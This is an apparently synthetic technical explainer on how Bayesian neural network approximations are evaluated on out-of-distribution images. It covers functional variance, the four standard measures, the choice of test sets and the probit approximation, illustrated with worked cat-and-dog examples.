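# Evaluating Bayesian Neural Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data with AUROC, Softmax Confidence, Negative Log-Likelihood and Calibration Error

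## Bayesian neural networks, functional variance and out-of-distribution data

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. It makes predictions by averaging over many plausible settings of those weights. Much of the interest in BNNs comes from the fact that ordinary networks often give high probability to wrong answers, especially for inputs unlike their training data. Researchers call test inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source.

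Nobody can compute a BNN of useful size exactly, so researchers use approximations, and they usually support a new one with four measurements on OOD data. Mean confidence is the average of the largest class probability. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks ID inputs above OOD inputs. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises low probability on the true label, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. All four are normally computed from the final class probabilities, but the claim they are used to support is usually about how much the plausible networks differ from one another, and on which inputs.

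### Logits, posterior and prediction by averaging

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$, say a photograph, into $K$ real numbers called logits, $f_w(x) = (f_1, \dots, f_K)$, where $w$ stands for all the weights together. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network with the two classes "cat" and "dog" and logits of 3 and 0 gives "cat" a probability of $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.95$. The probabilities of the known classes always sum to one, so none is left for "neither". *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which returns one of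 the two even for a picture of a pizza.

The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each weight setting is before any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training labels in the dataset $D$ under the weights $w$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

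The usual prior is an isotropic Gaussian, which treats every weight as an independent draw from the same normal distribution centred on zero. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) doubted that this default reflects people's real beliefs about the weights. They found that, after ordinary training, the weights of fully connected networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, while those of convolutional networks were strongly correlated between neighbouring positions.

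Ordinary training is closely related to this scheme. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, plus a penalty on large weights called weight decay. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a penalty of $\|w\|^2/(2\gamma^2)$ is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$. A standard network trained with weight decay is therefore at a peak of the posterior, and is called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) network.

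A BNN uses the whole posterior instead of its peak. Its predictive distribution is the average of the class probabilities over all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability. In practice one draws $S$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_S$ and takes a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The order of operations matters here. Each sample's logits go through softmax first, and the averaging comes afterwards, over probabilities.

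### The common approximations

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, so the approximation contains no correlations between weights. An optimiser adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the posterior.

The Laplace approximation centres a single Gaussian on the weights of a trained MAP network. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, so the variance is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The method needs no retraining, and a version that needs less compute applies it only to the last layer and keeps the earlier layers fixed.

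SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights that gradient descent passes through late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. It then averages the network's predictions over weights sampled from that Gaussian.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior and keeps some of its positions as samples. Given enough computation, the samples follow the true posterior, so HMC serves as a reference. The computation required is extreme. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

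Papers also compare these methods with deep ensembles, which have no explicit posterior and average the predictions of several networks, often five, trained from different random starts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) attributes their reputation to benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 in which they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. The accepted explanation is that networks trained from different starts settle in different basins of the loss, while a single Gaussian describes only the area around one. Izmailov and colleagues gave a Bayesian reason for the comparison by showing that ensemble predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were. However, the ensembles' lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

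Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested variational, Laplace and ensemble-like methods with four families of prior on three image datasets. The choice of approximation method had a large effect on accuracy, NLL and calibration, while the choice of prior family had very little.

### Functional variance

Let $q(w)$ be the approximate posterior. The functional variance at an input $x$ is the variance of the network's logits at that input when the weights vary according to $q$:

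$$V(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{w \sim q}\,[\, f_w(x) \,]$$

With $K$ classes this is a $K \times K$ covariance matrix, with one variance for each logit on its diagonal. To estimate it, one passes $x$ through each sampled network and computes the variance of the results. It needs no label. (The same phrase has another meaning in statistics: the information criterion of Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, uses it for the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the training data.)

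In an invented example, a cat-and-dog classifier trained on daylight photographs has four posterior samples. The dog logit is 0 in all four to keep the arithmetic simple, so the probabilities depend only on the cat logit.

| Photograph | Cat logit in the four samples | Mean | Variance | Averaged probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | 2.8, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
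| Cat at night | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| Pizza | −1, 1, 5, 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 |

The daylight cat and the pizza have the same mean logit, and a single network with a cat logit of 3 would give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for both. Averaging the probabilities over the four samples keeps the daylight cat at 0.95 but lowers the pizza to 0.75, because the sampled networks disagree about the pizza.

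The example has the pattern people hope for, with little variance near the training data and much more far away. The reasoning is that a weight setting whose function misses the training labels has a low likelihood, and so little posterior probability. The remaining functions must therefore roughly agree around the training inputs. Elsewhere no label constrains them, so they can diverge.

Neither the model nor the approximation guarantees high functional variance on out-of-distribution data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) gives an example where two priors for the same network both fit the data well but lead to vastly different uncertainty. An approximation can also underestimate the variance of the true posterior. In *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors*, Uppal, Boomsma and colleagues (2023) fitted a network of 105 weights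 to 70 points from a wave-shaped curve, with a gap in the middle. In the regions without data, the mean-field method showed far less spread than HMC.

### Why spread in the weights is a poor guide

An approximate posterior can't be judged by how widely it spreads the weights. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-weight network, $f(x) = w_1 \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing $w_1$ by any positive number and multiplying $w_2$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, the pairs (2, 3) and (0.2, 30) both return 6 at $x = 1$ and agree at every other input. A distribution spread widely along this family of pairs therefore has zero functional variance despite the large variance in its weights.

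The linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the MAP weights, puts the relation into a formula. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights and $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, then

$$V(x) = J(x)\, \Sigma\, J(x)^{\top}$$

Uncertainty about a weight adds to the functional variance at $x$ only to the extent that the output at $x$ depends on that weight. Roy and colleagues use this to explain the known problem that networks sampled from a Laplace approximation fit their own training data badly. A large network has many directions in weight space along which very small steps leave its training outputs unchanged. The data does not constrain these directions, so the Laplace Gaussian keeps the full width of the prior along them. This width does not affect the linearised model's outputs on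 the training inputs, but the full network is nonlinear, and a long step along such a direction does change its outputs there. The functional variance is therefore too high on the training inputs, where it should be low.

Mean-field variational inference is overconfident in weight space, as textbooks say, but this doesn't always make its predictions overconfident. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that in Bayesian linear regression with the usual prior, the method's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as that of the exact posterior.

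An example with two weights shows how. Suppose the model is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ plus noise, all training inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the inverse covariance of the exact posterior is $\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$. The output variance, $x^{\top} \Sigma x$, is then 2/21, about 0.10, at (1, 1), which is on the line, and 2 at (1, −1), which is off it. The mean-field solution gives each weight a variance of 1/11 and no correlation, so the output variance is 2/11, about 0.18, at both inputs. This is nearly twice the exact value at (1, 1) and one eleventh of it at (1, −1), and the variance no longer distinguishes the familiar input from the unfamiliar one. The proof covers only linear models, so the same failure is possible but not proven for deep classifiers.

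### Uncertainty about the model and noise in the labels

Low confidence can also come from ambiguity in the input, even when functional variance is zero. If a photograph is so blurred that half of all people would label it "cat" and half "dog", every sampled network may correctly return logits of 0 and 0, which gives an averaged probability of 0.5 and a functional variance of zero. For another photograph, the four cat logits might be −5, −5, 5 and 5, which also gives an averaged probability of 0.5 but a variance of 25. More training photographs could resolve the disagreement between networks in the second case, but they would not reduce the ambiguity in the first.

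Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. Functional variance concerns only the epistemic kind. In regression, the total variance is the variance of the noise plus the variance of the function, while in classification softmax mixes the two kinds of uncertainty into one set of probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the class of models and the input features.

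### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Semantic shift is one of the two main ways OOD inputs differ from the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as the appearance of classes that the training data did not contain. As in the pizza example, no prediction can be right, because the correct class is not among the options.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A cat at night is still a cat, and the classifier can still label it correctly. Any amount of functional variance is welcome for the pizza, but for the cat at night high variance helps only to the extent that the network makes more mistakes in the dark.

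Real test sets often differ from the training data in both the classes and the style of their images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) note in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that networks trained on ImageNet photographs are commonly tested on scenes from another collection, Places, which differ in both ways.

### Judging an approximation by its predictions

An approximate posterior for a large network cannot be compared directly with the true one, because the normalizing constant $Z$ is an integral over millions of weights with no closed form, and the posterior has many separate peaks. Even HMC gives only samples, and it needs more compute than most researchers have. Researchers therefore look at predictions instead. Uppal and colleagues explicitly use the network's final performance to measure how good the posterior approximation is, and they interpret a lower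 NLL on OOD points as a sign that functional variance grows away from the data.

Izmailov and colleagues warned in 2021 that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate approximation of the Bayesian average. They knew of no scalable method that anyone had checked directly against the true posterior on practical networks. In the pizza example, four sampled networks with a functional variance of 10 gave "cat" a probability of 0.75. One ordinary network with a cat logit of 1.09 gives the same probability with no functional variance, so the probability alone does not show whether functional variance is present.

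## Choosing the test data and the measures that can be computed on it

The four measures come from two lines of work: mean confidence and AUROC from detecting unfamiliar inputs, and NLL and ECE under shift from studying whether probabilities stay trustworthy when the inputs change. Researchers only later offered all four as evidence about a posterior.

### How the four measures came together

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether a classifier's output probabilities can be used to detect its mistakes and inputs from a different source. It scored each input by the largest softmax probability, now usually called confidence, and evaluated the scores with AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC also avoids a problem with accuracy. If 99% of inputs are in-distribution, a detector that labels every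 input "in-distribution" is 99% accurate but detects no out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into OOD test sets, whereas earlier work often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported mean confidence on OOD data. Their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise, and they concluded that confidence is misleading when viewed in isolation. Despite being badly overconfident, the classifier still reached an AUROC of 90% on the same noise, because it was usually even more confident on real digits.

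NLL and ECE entered these evaluations through *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019), which measured both on test images that were made steadily harder. Ovadia et al. argued that a clean test set is too easy a test, because temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one constant after training) gives good calibration there but can fail after a mild shift. They hoped to see uncertainty rise as accuracy fell, with calibration staying about constant. Their comparison included single networks and temperature scaling, neither of which has a distribution over weights, so they evaluated predictions and made no claim about functional variance.

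*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al., 2021) uses all four measures. One table reports mean confidence and AUROC, averaged over several datasets of unseen classes, and one figure plots NLL and ECE against the intensity of a shift. In the table, mean confidence serves as a performance measure, with lower values being better.

### Four claims about the posterior

An appendix by Uppal and colleagues spells out what the numbers are supposed to show about a BNN. It makes one claim for each measure:

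| Result on OOD data | What it is taken to show |
|---|---|
| Low mean confidence | The model is uncertain about data it has not seen |
| High AUROC | The model does not misclassify unseen data with high confidence |
| Low NLL | Functional variance grows away from the training data |
| Low ECE | Confidence falls along with accuracy |

They describe confidence and AUROC cautiously, as "hinting at the quality of the posterior". They make a stronger claim for NLL and ECE, which are meant to ensure that the approximation avoids undesirable regions of the posterior and learns the right variance in the function. The sections below test each claim.

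The choice of data creates a difficulty for the NLL claim. NLL requires a correct label, so it can be computed only on inputs that still belong to the training classes, such as rotated digits or blurred photographs. Many of these inputs remain fairly close to the training data. NLL cannot be computed on the inputs furthest from the training data, where functional variance ought to be largest.

### Why unseen classes leave only confidence and AUROC

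The protocol follows Ovadia and colleagues, who reported only quantities that depend on the predictions alone for datasets of unseen classes, because these datasets have no correct labels.

For the cat-and-dog classifier in the earlier example, the NLL can be computed on the cat at night but not on the pizza. The averaged probability of "cat" is 0.79 and the true label is "cat", so the cat photograph contributes −ln 0.79, about 0.24, to the NLL. The network has no output for "pizza", and setting that probability to zero makes the NLL infinite for every method.

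ECE does give a finite number if one counts every prediction on unseen classes as wrong, but the number is redundant. ECE sorts the $N$ predictions into confidence bins $B_m$ and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin. With an accuracy of zero everywhere,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{conf}(x_n),$$

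which is the mean confidence. A paper that reported both on FMNIST or SVHN would be printing one measurement twice.

Confidence and AUROC need no class labels, so they can be computed on data with covariate shift, but it is unclear whether higher or lower values are better. If a network recognises cats at night as reliably as cats in daylight, its confidence should be equally high for both, and an AUROC of 0.5 between the two sets is the right result.

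| Measure | Data required | Unseen classes | Known classes, changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | OOD inputs | Lower is better | Should follow accuracy |
| AUROC | OOD and ID inputs | Higher is better | No fixed good direction |
| NLL | Labelled inputs | Undefined or infinite | Lower is better |
| ECE | Labelled inputs | Equals mean confidence | Lower is better |

### The track with unseen classes

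Daxberger et al. and Uppal et al. ran nearly the same experiment. Both trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Uppal et al. report that LeNet has 44,000 weights and the WideResNet has over 2.7 million.

The MNIST network then receives images from three other datasets of the same format: FMNIST (items of clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters). The CIFAR-10 network receives SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms and churches) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of a hundred other classes). Each out-of-distribution dataset gives a mean confidence, and comparing its individual confidences with those from the ordinary test set gives the AUROC. Both papers average each measure over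 the three datasets.

Some papers use predictive entropy instead of confidence. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches ln 10, about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally. Uppal and colleagues plotted the share of OOD images below each entropy level, and a good method has most of its images near 2.30. They describe this as a test under covariate shift, but it belongs to the semantic track because clothing and Japanese characters are unseen classes. Choosing entropy or confidence seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a score closely related to entropy, the distance of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, gave AUROCs highly correlated with those from confidence.

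### The track with rotated and corrupted images

In a shifted test set, the images change but keep their labels. MNIST test digits can be rotated by increasing angles, and CIFAR-10 has ready-made corrupted copies of its test set at five levels of intensity. Computing NLL and ECE at each angle or level gives a curve for each method. These curves are more informative than a single average because methods that perform equally well on clean images can differ as the shift grows. Ovadia and colleagues found that the methods had similarly low ECE at small shifts, but deep ensembles had the lowest ECE at large ones.

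Papers vary in how many corruptions they test. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of distortion at five intensities and showed the spread of results across types at each intensity. The corruption figure in Uppal and colleagues covers only Gaussian blur. A good result on blur doesn't show how the method would do on noise or fog, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about covariate shift.

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so predicting 9 is sensible, but the NLL is still computed against the label 6. Large rotations therefore change the relation between image and label, and the test is no longer pure covariate shift. The part of the curve at moderate angles is easier to interpret.

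### Near and far test sets

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual division of unseen classes into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data in some way, and far-OOD inputs, which are more distinct. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near because its buses and wolves resemble CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs, while SVHN and LSUN are far. For a network trained on MNIST, EMNIST is near and FMNIST is far.

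In the detailed tables of Daxberger and colleagues, AUROC depends noticeably on the choice of out-of-distribution set. Their ordinary network trained on MNIST had an AUROC of 98.9% on FMNIST, 97.0% on KMNIST and 93.5% on EMNIST. The one trained on CIFAR-10 had 94.5% on LSUN, 91.8% on SVHN and 90.1% on CIFAR-100. When the ordinary network already reaches 98% or 99% on a far set, a better posterior can improve the score only slightly.

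Near sets have a different problem, because the protocol treats low confidence as the right answer for every letter in EMNIST, even though a handwritten O can be indistinguishable from a zero. A person who could answer only with digits would also confidently call it a zero.

A dataset that looks very different from the training data to a person is also not always easy for a network to detect. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, an MNIST network separated digits from Omniglot, a collection of other handwritten characters, with an AUROC of 96, but from notMNIST, a set of printed letters, with only 85. Their CIFAR-100 network did slightly worse on pure noise (88) than on real photographs of scenes (91). More recently, Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, were not much better than chance at telling ordinary test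 photographs from images of striped textures. Calling a dataset "far" therefore doesn't guarantee an easy test, and a paper should show the result for each dataset instead of relying on the label.

### What an average over several sets hides

An average over three OOD sets gives equal weight to each, so two easy sets can outvote a hard one. Daxberger and colleagues' own numbers contain an example. They compared the ordinary MAP network with the version of the last-layer Laplace approximation that they had found most robust under shift:

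| AUROC, trained on MNIST | EMNIST | KMNIST | FMNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 93.5 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.3 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 96.4 |

Averaged over the three test sets, the MAP network leads the Laplace approximation by only a tenth of a point. The Laplace approximation leads by 0.8 points on EMNIST, the hardest set, and trails by about half a point on the other two. A reader interested in inputs that resemble the training data would therefore draw a different conclusion from one interested in unfamiliar inputs, and the average supports neither conclusion.

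Averages can also hide mistakes. In the same detailed table, SWAG has an AUROC of 98.9 on EMNIST and 93.6 on FMNIST, the reverse of the pattern for every other method. Its confidence values are reversed too, so the EMNIST and FMNIST values are probably swapped in that row, which would not change the averages.

The random start of training also affects results more on some datasets than on others. The MAP network's mean confidence on SVHN was 77.5 with an uncertainty of 2.9 points, while the uncertainty on CIFAR-100 was 0.1 points. A two-point difference between methods on SVHN may therefore be due to chance, and it still affects the average across datasets.

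### Test sets that mix the two kinds of shift

Some benchmarks score images of known classes as if the classes were unknown. *URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for Bayesian deep learning, uses FMNIST and KMNIST as OOD sets for MNIST, SVHN and STL10 for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-Sketch for ImageNet. Nine of STL10's ten classes (all but "monkey") are also in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of ImageNet's own classes. *URSABench* averages AUROC over models and OOD sets to get a single "robustness" score.

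If a CIFAR-10 network recognises the cats in STL10 as confidently as those in its own test set, its AUROC on those images will be close to 0.5 and its robustness score will drop, although most people would call this behaviour robust. A less capable network that is unsure about every STL10 image would score higher.

Such a dataset is still usable if one divides it by class. The monkey images can be evaluated with confidence and AUROC. The other nine classes have correct labels, so accuracy, NLL and ECE apply to them. The same division helps with pairs such as ImageNet and Places, where both the classes and the image style change, although the change in style still affects the results on the unseen classes.

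### Recommendations and practice since 2023

The standard datasets drew criticism well before 2025. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, objected that researchers typically tested new Bayesian methods only on small, curated datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, with artificial shifts. They turned to WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and used six of them, including photographs from wildlife cameras, satellite images and product reviews. The data are labelled, so the collection suits accuracy, NLL and ECE. (Daxberger and colleagues had already added five WILDS datasets to their own evaluation.)

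A realistic dataset can still give misleading results. Seligmann and colleagues also ran some methods on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and found that much of the loss in performance came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using stored averages. Because this fault was in another part of the network, the dataset was less useful for comparing posteriors.

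Li and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers decide whether a network should detect a shift or predict correctly despite it. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, a correct prediction is usually more useful than a warning, and designers build networks to give the same prediction under such changes. Using that prediction to detect the change works against the design. If the aim is detection, Li and colleagues recommend separating semantic shift from covariate shift.

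Their experiment with outlier exposure supports running both tracks. Outlier exposure trains a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a collection of outlier images. It improved detection on most of their datasets with unseen classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift. Measuring only confidence and AUROC would have missed this loss and made the method look like a clear success.

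The choice of in-distribution test data also affects AUROC. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network should make less confident predictions on them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the in-distribution set, AUROC against images of unseen classes fell to around 0.6. Two papers that use the same OOD data but different in-distribution test sets can therefore report different AUROCs for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

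They also make an argument about BNNs specifically. Functional variance reflects a shortage of data, so it should shrink as the training set grows, even though out-of-distribution inputs remain just as far from the training distribution. They fitted a Laplace approximation to a last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and as they added training images, detection got worse and approached the MAP network's performance. This is a good reason to state the size of the training set and, where possible, to vary it. It is less clear that the result holds when the whole network is Bayesian. More images narrow the posterior over a last layer on fixed features, but the functions of a flexible network might still disagree far from those images.

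Recent BNN papers have adopted only some of this. In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and computed accuracy, NLL and ECE on corrupted copies of the test set, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. The comparison included temperature scaling, fitted on clean data and left unchanged for all corruptions. This shifted-image track is broader and stricter than the one in the 2021 and 2023 papers. David also reported the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

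The track with unseen classes was more limited. For the CIFAR-100 networks, it consisted of AUROC on SVHN, with predictive entropy as the score. SVHN is a far out-of-distribution set. The new method's AUROC varied by about two points between training runs, roughly as much as its lead over the MAP network (0.867 against 0.849). CIFAR-10 would have been the obvious near set to add.

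## Softmax confidence and how functional variance lowers it

Mean confidence is the easiest of the four measures to compute. Over the $N$ inputs of a dataset it is

$$\text{mean confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x_n, D)$$

With $K$ classes, the lowest possible mean confidence is $1/K$, which occurs when every class gets the same probability on every input. Papers on BNNs cite low mean confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as evidence that the sampled networks disagree there. Disagreement does lower confidence, and for two classes a short formula gives the amount. The formula also shows that other things can lower confidence just as much.

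### The formula for two classes

A classifier with two classes needs only one logit, $f$, the difference between the logits for "cat" and "dog". The sigmoid function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into the probability of "cat". Suppose the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights, with covariance $\Sigma$. If one linearises the network around those weights, the logit at $x$ is Gaussian too. Its mean $m$ is the MAP network's logit, and its variance $v = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$ is the functional variance. The predictive probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian:

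$$p = \int \sigma(a)\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid m, v)\, da$$

This integral has no closed form, but the probit approximation, which dates from the early 1990s, comes close. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, apply it in three steps:

1. Replace $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$. This value of $\lambda$ gives the two curves the same slope at zero.
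2. Average over $a$. Since $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw $z$ lies below $\lambda a$, the average is the probability that $z - \lambda a$ is negative. That difference is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 v$, so the answer is $\Phi\bigl(\lambda m / \sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 v}\bigr)$.
3. Turn $\Phi$ back into a sigmoid with the same substitution.

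The result is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

Functional variance divides the logit by a number greater than one, which pulls the probability towards one half. A logit of 4 with no variance gives a confidence of 0.982. With a variance of 16, the divisor is $\sqrt{1 + 2\pi} \approx 2.70$, the logit shrinks to 1.48, and the confidence is 0.815. Numerical integration gives 0.82, so the approximation is about half a percentage point too low here. Small variances have little effect. With $v = 1$, the confidence is still 0.967.

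As with the pizza, an ordinary network can match this confidence, here with a logit of 1.48 and no variance. Confidence depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, so a small mean and a large variance can give the same value. The same is true of confidence averaged over a dataset.

The divisor is always positive, so the logit keeps its sign. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Bayesian network therefore makes the same two-class decisions as the MAP network and has the same accuracy. This holds for the linearised formula, but a method that samples whole networks can change the decisions.

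The formula also assumes that the logit is Gaussian. In the earlier pizza example, the four sampled logits (−1, 1, 5 and 7) had mean 3 and variance 10. The formula gives a probability of 0.79, while averaging the four sampled probabilities gave 0.75. The results differ because the four logits do not look much like draws from a Gaussian.

### More than two classes

With more classes, the logits have a vector of means and a covariance matrix, and the average of softmax over a Gaussian has no closed form either. Averaging the numerator and denominator of softmax separately gives the wrong answer, even though the mean of $e^a$ for a Gaussian $a$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is exactly $e^{m + v/2}$. For a cat logit with mean 4 and variance 16 and a dog logit fixed at 0, this method gives a cat probability of $e^{12}/(e^{12}+1)$, which is above 0.9999, so variance would incorrectly raise confidence.

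Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, keep the separate averages but replace the exponential with a sigmoid or a normal cumulative distribution function for each class. This makes the averages bounded and easy to compute. They prove that the error from the probit step does not grow with the number of classes. Their method requires a network with one of these output layers instead of softmax.

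For softmax networks there is an extended probit approximation, which shrinks each logit by its own factor:

$$p(y = c \mid x, D) \approx \frac{\exp(\kappa_c m_c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(\kappa_i m_i)}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_{ii}/8}}$$

Here $v_{ii}$ is the variance of logit $i$. Daxberger and colleagues made this extended formula the default for classification in their software library for Laplace approximations. It ignores the covariances between logits, which can matter a lot. Suppose the cat and dog logits have means 4 and 0 and a variance of 16 each. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, their difference stays at 4 and the true probability of "cat" is 0.982. If they vary independently, their difference has variance 32 and the two-class formula gives 0.748. The extended formula gives 0.815 in both cases.

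A general alternative is to sample logit vectors from the Gaussian and average their softmax outputs. Another is the Laplace bridge, which converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, and takes the mean of the Dirichlet.

The choice between sampling and the bridge can move mean confidence more than the choice of posterior does. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, compared the two methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Both used the same last-layer Laplace posterior, with a Kronecker-factored covariance (one built from two small matrices). On the house numbers of SVHN, mean confidence was 0.484 with 1,000 samples and 0.648 with the bridge. On CIFAR-10's own test images, it was 0.857 with sampling and 0.966 with the bridge. The AUROC hardly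 differed, at 0.939 and 0.934. Because the posterior was the same, the 16-point gap in OOD confidence came from the numerical method for the final integral, so confidences from papers that compute this integral differently cannot be compared directly.

### Four photographs and three models

The same small example illustrates all the measures from here on. The cat-and-dog classifier outputs logits of 5, 4, 3 and 1 for four in-distribution (ID) photographs taken in daylight, and 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5 for four photographs taken at night. A positive logit means "cat", so the network labels all four night photographs "cat". Their true labels are 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 is a cat and 0 is a dog, so the network is right on two of the four.

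Three models share these mean logits and differ only in functional variance:

- Model A is the MAP network, with $v = 0$ everywhere.
- Model B has $v = 10$ on every input, in daylight and at night.
- Model C has $v = 1$ on the daylight photographs and $v = 20$ on the night photographs.

Model C has the pattern that people hope for in a BNN. Model B is just as uncertain about familiar inputs as about unfamiliar ones. The two-class formula gives these confidences:

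| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, logit 4.5, a cat | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.819 |
| Night, logit 3.5, a dog | 0.971 | 0.829 | 0.764 |
| Night, logit 2, a dog | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.662 |
| Night, logit 0.5, a cat | 0.622 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
| **Mean over the night photographs** | **0.866** | **0.745** | **0.697** |
| Mean over the daylight photographs | 0.915 | 0.792 | 0.895 |

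On the shifted photographs, where lower confidence is usually considered better, model C ranks first at 17 points below model A, and model B ranks second at 12 points below. But model B also lost about 12 points on the daylight photographs, while model C lost only 2. Reporting only the shifted photographs would therefore be misleading, because model B would appear to achieve most of model C's improvement.

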